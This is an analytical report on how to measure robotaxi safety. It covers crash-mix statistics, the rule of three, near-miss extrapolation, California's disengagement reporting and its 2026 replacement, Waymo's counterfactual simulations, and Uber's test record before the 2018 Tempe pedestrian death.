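Total crashes fall by 47%, while serious crashes rise by 50%. Before the change, type B accounted for only 2% of all crashes but two-thirds of the serious ones.

The total number of crashes reliably predicts serious crashes only if the mix of crash types and the probability that each type is serious stay about the same. If every type became half as common and those probabilities didn't change, serious crashes would halve too. But if the original fleet began to serve faster roads and 0.3% of type A crashes became serious, the serious-crash rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.05 per million miles with no increase in total crashes.

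If the company counts crashes by type, the total won't mislead it, but it will need more data. Over 10 million miles, it would expect type A crashes to fall from 100 to 50, a clear change, and type B crashes to rise from two to four. But even if the true type B rate had not changed, chance alone would produce four or more crashes about one time in seven. The company would also need to know how often each type is serious, and its own fleet would have too few serious crashes to estimate this. It would have to use probabilities from crashes of human-driven cars, which might not apply if robotaxis brake earlier or hit things at different speeds.

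### The rule of three and 275 million miles

A company that waited to count serious crashes could fail to notice that its fleet had become more dangerous. In the invented fleet, the expected number of serious crashes in 10 million miles is 0.3 before the software change and 0.45 after it. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of having none is 74% before the change and 64% after it. The most likely outcome is therefore no serious crashes in either period.

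Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a spotless record proves. If serious crashes occur at a rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is:

P(no serious crashes) = e^(−r × n)

A clean record is still reasonably compatible with any rate that would give it at least a 5% chance of occurring. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives r × n = 3.00, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. After 10 million clean miles, the bound is 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, ten times the true rate of the invented fleet before the change. The actual rate may be lower than the bound.

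Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance would be about 240 million miles.

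Waymo has now driven about this far without a human at the wheel, but these distances assume no deaths. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the distance needed to match Kalra and Paddock's benchmark rises to about 435 million miles. A company that wanted to estimate its death rate to within 20%, and not just show that it was below a limit, would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The calculation also assumes that the fleet's risk is constant, so miles driven with older software or on easier roads may not count towards the required distance.

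Testing for less severe events requires much shorter distances. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. But such a record shows only a low rate of minor events. Estimating the death rate from it requires the probabilities in the crash-mix formula or some other way to extrapolate.

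### Extrapolating from near-misses to contact

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often something more extreme than anything in the data will happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For traffic, the idea is to measure how close vehicles come to colliding and work out from the closest calls how often they will make contact. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) proposes this for autonomous vehicles because traditional methods need such long distances without an incident. The method has four steps:

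1. **Choose a measure of closeness that reaches a known value at contact.** The usual one is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. The value is zero at contact.
2. **Collect the extremes.** The analyst can divide the data into blocks, such as encounters between vehicles, and keep the lowest time-to-collision from each. Alternatively, the analyst can keep every value below a chosen threshold.
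3. **Fit a curve to them.** Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of large blocks follow a known family of distributions, just as averages tend towards a bell curve. Analysts reverse the sign of time-to-collision, so that larger values mean closer calls and contact is still zero.
4. **Extend the curve to contact.** The area beyond zero is the estimated probability that a block contains a collision. Multiplying it by the number of blocks gives the expected number of collisions.

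For blocks, the curve is the generalised extreme value distribution:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + γ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/γ)}

Here z is the time-to-collision with its sign reversed, and G(z) is the probability that a block's closest call is no closer than z. The parameter μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and γ the shape of its tail. The probability of contact is 1 − G(0).

Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car study. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had radar signals good enough to yield a minimum time-to-collision. The fitted values were μ = −1.21, σ = 0.21 and γ = −0.096, so a typical near-crash came within about 1.2 seconds of contact. These values give a probability of contact of about 0.00023 per event, or 0.09 expected crashes over roughly 400 events, whereas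 the drivers had 14 crashes.

A small change in the shape of the tail changes the forecast greatly. If γ were zero instead of −0.096, the forecast would be about 1.25 crashes, nearly 14 times as high, and 29 observations are too few to distinguish reliably between the two values. Jonasson and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the forecast, 0.07 to 0.09, is therefore probably much too narrow. But even 1.25 crashes is far below 14, so uncertainty about the tail does not explain the forecast's failure.

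The better explanation is that the near-crashes and the crashes were different kinds of event. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-start traffic, while all the near-crashes with usable measurements happened at higher speeds. The curve described near-misses at those higher speeds, so extending it could not predict minor collisions in stop-start traffic. The published version, *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzén, 2014), reported a "severe discrepancy" between the two groups and concluded that the rear-end crashes, not the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety.

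Other tests that Jonasson and colleagues describe went better, but still don't justify much confidence. On a short stretch of highway, a model based on how close cars came to the edge of the road predicted 12 departures a year, compared with an average of 1.8 road-departure crashes. These numbers are compatible because a car can leave the road without hitting anything. Another team watched traffic at 12 junctions in Indiana for eight hours each and estimated the number of right-angle collisions over four years. The estimate for one junction was 387, which was above the chart's upper limit of 50.

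The choice of measure affects all of these forecasts. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review, concludes that no single measure is valid everywhere. Simple time-to-collision suits cars that follow one another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) presents one that treats each car as a moving rectangle and also detects near-misses with kerbs and medians. It was applied to data from autonomous vehicles at 28 sites in Miami. The paper defines "crash risk" as the probability that time-to-collision falls below a chosen critical value, not as the rate of actual crashes.

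Few researchers can check such forecasts for automated vehicles against real collisions. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value models to data from Waymo's sensors, but the data set is anonymous and gives no location, date or time. With no crashes to compare against, the researchers tested their model on held-back near-misses. A model can predict near-misses correctly and still be wrong about collisions, as the 100-Car result shows.

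### From contact to severity

Even a perfect forecast of collisions would not show which ones would be serious. A car one metre behind another and closing at 1 metre per second has a time-to-collision of one second, as does a car 20 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second. If neither brakes and each hits a vehicle of equal mass, with the two moving off together, the Delta-V is about 1 mph in the first collision and about 22 mph in the second, and only the second is likely to put anyone in hospital.

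To forecast serious crashes, an analyst therefore needs a second model that estimates the impact speed if contact occurs and the probability of serious injury at that speed. For pedestrians and cyclists, the model needs the vehicle's speed and the way it strikes them instead of Delta-V. The result is the probability that a crash is serious in the crash-mix formula, and the analyst has to estimate it separately for each type of crash.

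Near-misses may also be a poor source for that second model. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, examined crashes simulated from recordings of driving without a crash. These simulated crashes could differ substantially from real ones and tended to be less severe. One plausible reason is that people in near-misses usually notice the danger and brake, so the simulation starts with a driver who was already slowing down, whereas some of the worst real crashes involve drivers who never braked.

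## What disengagement rates measure

When a supervised test car is heading for a collision, the person behind the wheel usually takes over in time to prevent it. These takeovers are the closest thing automated driving has to a record of near-crashes, and California required companies to count them for more than a decade. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the counts each year with each company's test mileage, so anyone could calculate the average distance a company's cars drove between disengagements.

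### From takeover to annual report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the car or its operator had detected a failure of the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. A driver who switched the system off at the end of a shift did not have to report it.

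*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Mountain View. A pedestrian started to cross at a junction where a Waymo prototype was driving itself. The software decided to yield, but the car did not stop. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the Waymo rear-ended it.

The company then had to enter the event in its annual report, with the type of road, the party that initiated the takeover and a plain-language account of the cause. Banerjee and colleagues write that this event could be logged as the fault of another road user ("recklessly behaving road user") or of the software ("incorrect behavior prediction").

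The number of disengagements depends on people's judgement as well as on the software. A nervous test driver may take over when a cyclist wobbles, where a more relaxed one would wait to see what the car does. The company then decides whether safety required the takeover. It also chooses the routes, and a car on a quiet suburban road has fewer reasons to disengage than one in central San Francisco. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the rate reflects both the system and the test conditions.

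Company policy affected the early reports. Volkswagen attributed all its disengagements to the car, while Waymo attributed about half to the driver. Bosch and GM Cruise listed all of theirs as planned tests, although Banerjee and colleagues believe that only the tests were planned and the disengagements occurred naturally. The entries also varied in seriousness. Nissan counted a frozen software module and a failure to detect the vehicle ahead as one disengagement each.

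### Early comparisons with crashes

Banerjee and colleagues analysed reports covering September 2014 to November 2016, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1.1 million miles. Most of the accidents came from two companies. Adding up the two years of reports for the main testers gives:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (then Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2,285 | 25 |
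| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 | 14 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 35 | 1 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 41 | 1 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 57 | None reported |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 1.8 | None reported |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0.9 | None reported |

The disengagement rate is an inconsistent predictor of accidents across companies. Per mile, Cruise had about 65 times as many disengagements as Waymo and about 59 times as many accidents, so the two rates differed by nearly the same factor. But Delphi disengaged as often as Cruise and had about one twenty-eighth of its accident rate. If Mercedes-Benz had had Cruise's ratio of accidents to disengagements, it would have reported 67 accidents instead of none. Differences in roads and reporting habits could explain much of this variation, so a ratio from one company can't be applied to another.

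Later papers often repeat two percentages from this study. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite it as finding that 23% of crashes involved a disengagement and that 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. These figures are hard to reconcile because the 0.8% is 42 accidents divided by 5,328 disengagements, which is the right calculation only if every accident resulted from a disengagement. If only 23% of the accidents, or about ten, involved a disengagement, the share of disengagements that led to a crash was closer to 0.2%. Favarò and colleagues, using data up to 2017, put this share at one in 178, or about 0.6%.

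Song and colleagues read the reports of 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and coded each crash as a sequence of events. A disengagement appeared in 24% of the sequences, and 68% of the time the next event was the collision. This suggests that when a takeover preceded a crash, it often came too late or, as in Mountain View, helped cause the crash. Because the sample contained only crashes, it can't show how often takeovers end in one.

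The other 76% of crashes involved no disengagement. The most common pattern was a collision after the automated car had stopped, and 62% of all the crashes were rear-end collisions. A test driver can do little about a car approaching from behind, so a company could have very few disengagements even if its cars were hit often. Only 12% of the 168 crashes injured anyone, so even a reliable link between disengagements and these crashes would reveal little about deaths.

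Song and colleagues summarise two sets of regression models that Boggs, Khattak and colleagues produced in 2020. The first examined who initiated disengagements. Humans initiated 25% of those in the sample, and the share initiated by the cars rose month by month. Problems with planning, software or hardware made the car more likely to disengage by itself. The second examined crashes. Injuries were more likely when the other vehicle was travelling faster, the road had no marked centre line or the weather was not clear. Neither set tested whether a company's disengagement rate predicts its crashes.

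### Simulating what the car would have done

A takeover hides the outcome that matters most for a forecast, which is what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, tried to recover it with counterfactual simulation. They covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a test driver, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. For each takeover, Waymo proceeded as follows:

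1. It gave its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. The software was the version that had been running in the car that day.
2. It simulated where the software would have driven over the next few seconds.
3. It checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If not, it counted no contact.
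4. If the two did overlap, it replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a human would have reacted, including a response time and limits on braking and swerving.
5. If they still touched, it estimated the severity from the object struck, the impact speed and the angle.

The fourth step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the test driver sees that the pedestrian won't cross and takes over to keep moving. The driver behind never needs to brake. If a simulation let the Waymo slow down but replayed the recorded path of the car behind, it would produce a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

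More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Waymo didn't expect serious injuries from any of the 47, but eight involved an actual or predicted airbag deployment.

The actual contacts and the simulated ones were very different:

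| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Share of fatal US crashes on similar roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 5% |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 | 24% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 1% |
| Head-on, reversing, or struck by a pedestrian or cyclist | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| Leaving the road, hitting a fixed object, or striking a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0 | 60% |

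Test drivers had prevented nearly all the angled collisions, which are among the more dangerous kinds, but could not stop other people from hitting the car from behind. Anyone who looked only at the actual contacts would have concluded that the fleet's main problem was being hit from behind at low speed. Waymo also expected some risk of injury in 13 of the 29 simulated contacts, compared with four of the 18 actual ones.

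These results are a strong reason not to weight every takeover equally. If fewer than one in 1,000 would have ended in contact, almost all the takeovers counted were harmless. An update that halved the harmless takeovers and doubled the dangerous ones would still cut the total by about half.

The 99.9% figure does not apply directly to California's data, because Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement, including those California's definition left out. If the percentage refers to the same 6.1 million miles as the 27 takeovers that turned into simulated contacts, there were more than 27,000 takeovers in total, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo reported one every 5,170 miles in California for the year to November 2016. The place and the year differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in definition.

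Waymo's simulations use a model that gives one human response to each situation, but a real driver might be looking at a phone. Some simulated collisions might therefore never have happened, and some takeovers that Waymo classed as harmless might have prevented a crash. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. Schwall and colleagues also acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often severe crashes would occur.

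*DRARL* (2025) describes a method for sorting takeovers automatically, so that driving software can be retrained only on its real failures. The method predicts how nearby road users would normally move and checks whether any departed from the prediction, such as a car that suddenly cut in. If none did, it classes the takeover as casual. In a test, it correctly labelled 92.5% of 2,400 video frames from casual takeovers. But an unusual movement isn't necessarily dangerous, so the method can't replace an estimate of whether the cars would have collided.

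### The figures for 2025

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The advocacy group behind Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* calculated rates for three companies:

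| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used these figures to argue that Nuro, which supplies the technology for a planned Uber robotaxi, was not ready. The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. They therefore omit most of Waymo's driving in California.

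The gap between Zoox and Waymo is too large to be due to chance. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements instead of 20. But the companies may drive on different streets and define a reportable takeover differently, so the gap doesn't mean Zoox's software is three times as safe. Nuro's rate is much worse, though the company averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024. The totals alone can't show whether its software got worse, its routes got harder or its drivers became more careful.

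### Why California dropped disengagement reports

The California DMV originally wanted more detail about disengagements. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed that a company applying to test without a driver list its disengagements from the previous year, with their causes and remedies. Industry opposed this, and by December the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supported reporting system failures instead. The DMV adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026.

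California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly when a test driver is on board. It concludes that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Part of this reasoning is shaky because the statement describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, while the legal definition covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies may have reported more than they had to, but in that case the DMV could have enforced its definition.

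Three new measures replace disengagements, and companies had 120 days to start reporting them. The closest successor is the system failure, a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. During supervised testing, companies must report each system failure that leads the test driver to take over. This removes many precautionary takeovers from the count, but it may also remove the most informative ones. In all five of Waymo's simulated contacts with a predicted airbag deployment, the software was working and had started to brake. Other drivers created the danger, for example by running a stop sign in a lorry or driving on the wrong side of the road. The old definition covered takeovers needed for safety in such cases, but a company could now reasonably say that nothing had malfunctioned.

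Driverless cars have no test driver to take over, so the state counts their immobilisations. An immobilisation occurs when a car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. These are real hazards, and the measure leaves less room for interpretation than a driver's reason for taking over. San Francisco had many such stops in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals and Waymo cars halted in the road. But stopping is often the safest response when a car's software cannot work out how to proceed, so a company that reduced immobilisations by making its cars keep driving in those situations could make them more dangerous.

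The hard-braking measure is the most precise. During testing, companies must report each time a car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The requirement applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, where the DMV considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. This excludes slower city streets, where robotaxis meet many pedestrians. The DMV also dropped a plan to require companies to explain the cause of each event. Companies will name the object that triggered the braking, but that may not show whether the braking was necessary. Google's comparison of road segments supports using hard braking to identify dangerous roads, but does not show that it identifies dangerous software.

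The new measures are better defined, but nobody has shown that they predict serious crashes any better. The DMV justifies the change with industry comments and the new definitions, and cites no comparison of either set of measures with later crashes. The clearest improvement is in coverage. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report crashes, mileage, system failures and immobilisations for commercial services as well as test fleets, so researchers will be able to calculate rates for driving that the disengagement reports never covered.

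### A falling rate within one company

The trend in one company's disengagement rate is arguably informative, even if the rates can't be used to rank companies. If the same drivers follow the same rules on the same routes, a fall in disengagements should mean that the software handles more situations. Google used its figures this way. Automotive Fleet quotes the company as saying one type of disengagement went from one every 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later.

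*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) treats disengagements as recurrent events, like repeated breakdowns of a machine. California's reports gave the date of each disengagement and each car's monthly mileage, so an analyst can estimate how a fleet's rate changed over time and whether individual cars differed. This is a sound way to measure how reliably a system runs without interruption, but whether it also measures safety depends on how many of the interruptions were dangerous.

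The defence is weaker when the conditions change. Bosch's rate rose from one disengagement every 1.5 miles to one every 0.7 miles between its two early reports, but it attributed the disengagements to planned tests, so the increase may reflect the test programme more than the software. A company that moves from suburbs to a city centre may see its rate rise even as its software improves. Drivers also have a reason to intervene less if their company sets staff a target for the rate or needs a good figure for investors. The same problem affects any reading of Uber's intervention rate before its fatal crash in Tempe in 2018.

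Drivers' behavior can also change without any pressure from the company. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers took slightly longer to respond to an alert as a company's cumulative mileage grew. The correlation was weak, 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so it cannot explain a nearly sevenfold improvement like Google's. But it does mean that the disengagement rate can fall while drivers get slower to respond. The study also found that in most fleets the typical car improved over the years while the worst ones did not. Waymo was the exception, with a nearly eightfold fall in its median rate and less variation between cars.

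A falling rate is therefore reasonable evidence of progress if the company can show that its routes, drivers and reporting rules stayed the same. To draw conclusions about serious crashes, the company would also have to estimate which takeovers prevented a collision and how bad each collision would have been. Waymo can go further by running new software through the recorded takeovers, which holds the route and the driver's caution constant. This test is fair only if engineers have not already used those takeovers to improve the software. Schwall and colleagues chose not to publish results for their latest software on the 2019 takeovers because engineers had already used them in this way.

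## Uber's test record before the 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Before that night, Uber's operators had intervened far more often than its competitors' operators had, its cars had been in dozens of minor crashes, and a manager had warned executives about safety. Only some of this record concerned the failures that killed Herzberg, although all of it looked like missed warnings after her death.

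### The last six seconds

The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used the car's own data to establish what the software had detected and when:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
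|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
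| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were so poor. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each change of classification erased the record of her movement. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

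With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such emergencies, the software waited one second before responding, without alerting the operator, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel almost at the moment of impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

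Removing the one-second delay might not have saved her, because Uber also limited how quickly the software could build up braking force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have only cut the impact speed to 30–35 mph. Applying the maximum permitted braking at once would have cut it to about 18 mph, if the car had hit her at all. Losing the path history probably mattered more, because it wasted several seconds in which gentler braking would have been enough. Uber later ran the sensor data through new software that kept the history and allowed for jaywalking, and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

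### The two missing safeguards

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

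The other safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and didn't look up until one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It gave her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

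### Miles per intervention

Uber's intervention rate was poor for at least a year before the crash. In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on Scottsdale Road in Arizona, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Uber tracked "critical" interventions separately, and IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reports that the distance between these fell from 125 miles to 50 in a week, then rose to 160, fell to 115 and reached 196 by early March. Because the distance varied so much, a single week's figure was weak evidence of whether the software was improving.

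By March 2018, Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, and Cruise more than 1,200, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. These figures exaggerate the gap because Waymo and Cruise used a regulator's definition that left out routine takeovers, while Uber's figure came from internal documents. When Waymo counted every takeover around Phoenix in 2019, it had at least one every 226 miles. That distance is about 17 times Uber's target, though Waymo had had another year to improve.

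The rate alone could not show whether Uber's software was likely to hit a pedestrian. Wakabayashi reports that the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles, neither of which contributed to Herzberg's death. Interventions for people crossing away from crosswalks would have been much more relevant. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber trained them for these encounters. Reviewing them might have revealed that the software was discarding path history, especially if the review included cases where the car slowed late without anyone taking over. The NTSB gives no count of such cases, so the strength of this warning is unknown.

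An intervention rate can also improve because operators are paying less attention. If the software makes 100 errors that will each cause a collision unless the operator steps in, an attentive operator who catches 99 of them will have 99 interventions and one collision. A distracted operator who catches 90 will have about 9% fewer interventions but ten collisions.

Uber's operator had the same problem on a smaller scale. On her first loop of the route that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the car later hit Herzberg. Nothing happened, so those seconds counted as successful automated driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when an automated system rarely fails. Uber's system failed more often than its competitors' systems, but on the night of the crash it had driven for 19 minutes without a disengagement, which was evidently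 long enough for the operator to stop watching.

### Thirty-seven earlier crashes and incidents

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. Other vehicles rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged the stationary Uber car. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in the other two.

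In one of those two, an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which has little in common with the Tempe crash. In the other, the test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane into its path. This is the closest match to Tempe, because Herzberg was also partly in the car's lane shortly before the crash. But the NTSB does not say whether the software failed to detect the bollard, misjudged its position or planned a bad path around it, so the two crashes may not have had similar causes. Even a careful analyst would have had trouble predicting a pedestrian's death from these 37 events, and the total would have been misleading because in most of them other drivers hit Uber's cars.

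The absence of deaths on the test route was also weak evidence of safety. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2 miles. By the rule of three, that many miles without a death is compatible with a rate as high as one death per 187,000 miles.

### From two operators to one

When the operator in the Tempe crash joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. That autumn, Uber removed the second person and had the driver record events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2018) reports that the company made the change despite some employees' safety concerns.

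This decision is much more clearly connected to the crash than the earlier collisions are. The second operator might also have missed Herzberg, since watching for hazards was not that person's main job. But with a colleague in the next seat, the driver would have found it much harder to stream a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more work.

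Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem, so the true number of violators was probably higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. These violations were precursors in the strict sense, because phone use also removed the last safeguard, an attentive operator, in that crash.

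Other weaknesses suggested that Uber's self-driving unit was poorly managed more generally. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* found that the unit had a technical safety team but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations covered the safety manager's duties without experience in safety management. Uber also applied its drug-testing policy inconsistently and never tested the operator, even after the crash. This serious lapse shows that Uber did not enforce its own rules, which makes the unchecked phone use less surprising. However, drug testing would not have prevented this crash, because the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

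### Robbie Miller's email

On March 13, five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, six other executives and lawyers. He warned that the software was dangerous, that operators lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. Efrati made the email public that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

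According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote that Uber's cars had been damaged almost every other day in February, and that the company "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". That would be about 14 incidents in one month, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's count of 37 in a year and a half. MyJoyOnline quotes Miller as blaming most of the damage on the operators or the technology, whereas the NTSB's list mostly describes other people hitting Uber's cars. Miller may have included damage that occurred while people were driving manually, which the NTSB's count excluded. If he didn't, the records Uber gave the NTSB were incomplete.

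We can infer little about Herzberg's death from how often Uber's cars were damaged, because most of these incidents could have been scraped bumpers. Miller's complaint about how Uber handled individual incidents is more useful. According to Smart Cities Dive, he listed several that Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove onto and along a sidewalk. That car could easily have killed a pedestrian. The cause may have been unrelated to how the software responded to Herzberg, but Uber could not know what faults its cars had without investigating.

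Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller also asked Uber to put a second person back in each car. This proposal addressed one of the failures in the Tempe crash, and Uber adopted it when it resumed testing in December. Uber had only five days to act before the crash, but it could have paired its existing operators in that time by running fewer cars. It showed it could act quickly when it stopped all its public-road testing the day after the crash.

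### What other companies' records show

Warnings are easy to find after a death, and other companies had equally alarming intervention rates. In California's early reports, Mercedes-Benz and Bosch had a disengagement every mile or two, but neither company's testing led to a comparable death. A regulator that treated fewer than 13 miles between interventions as a sign of an imminent fatal crash would have raised false alarms about both.

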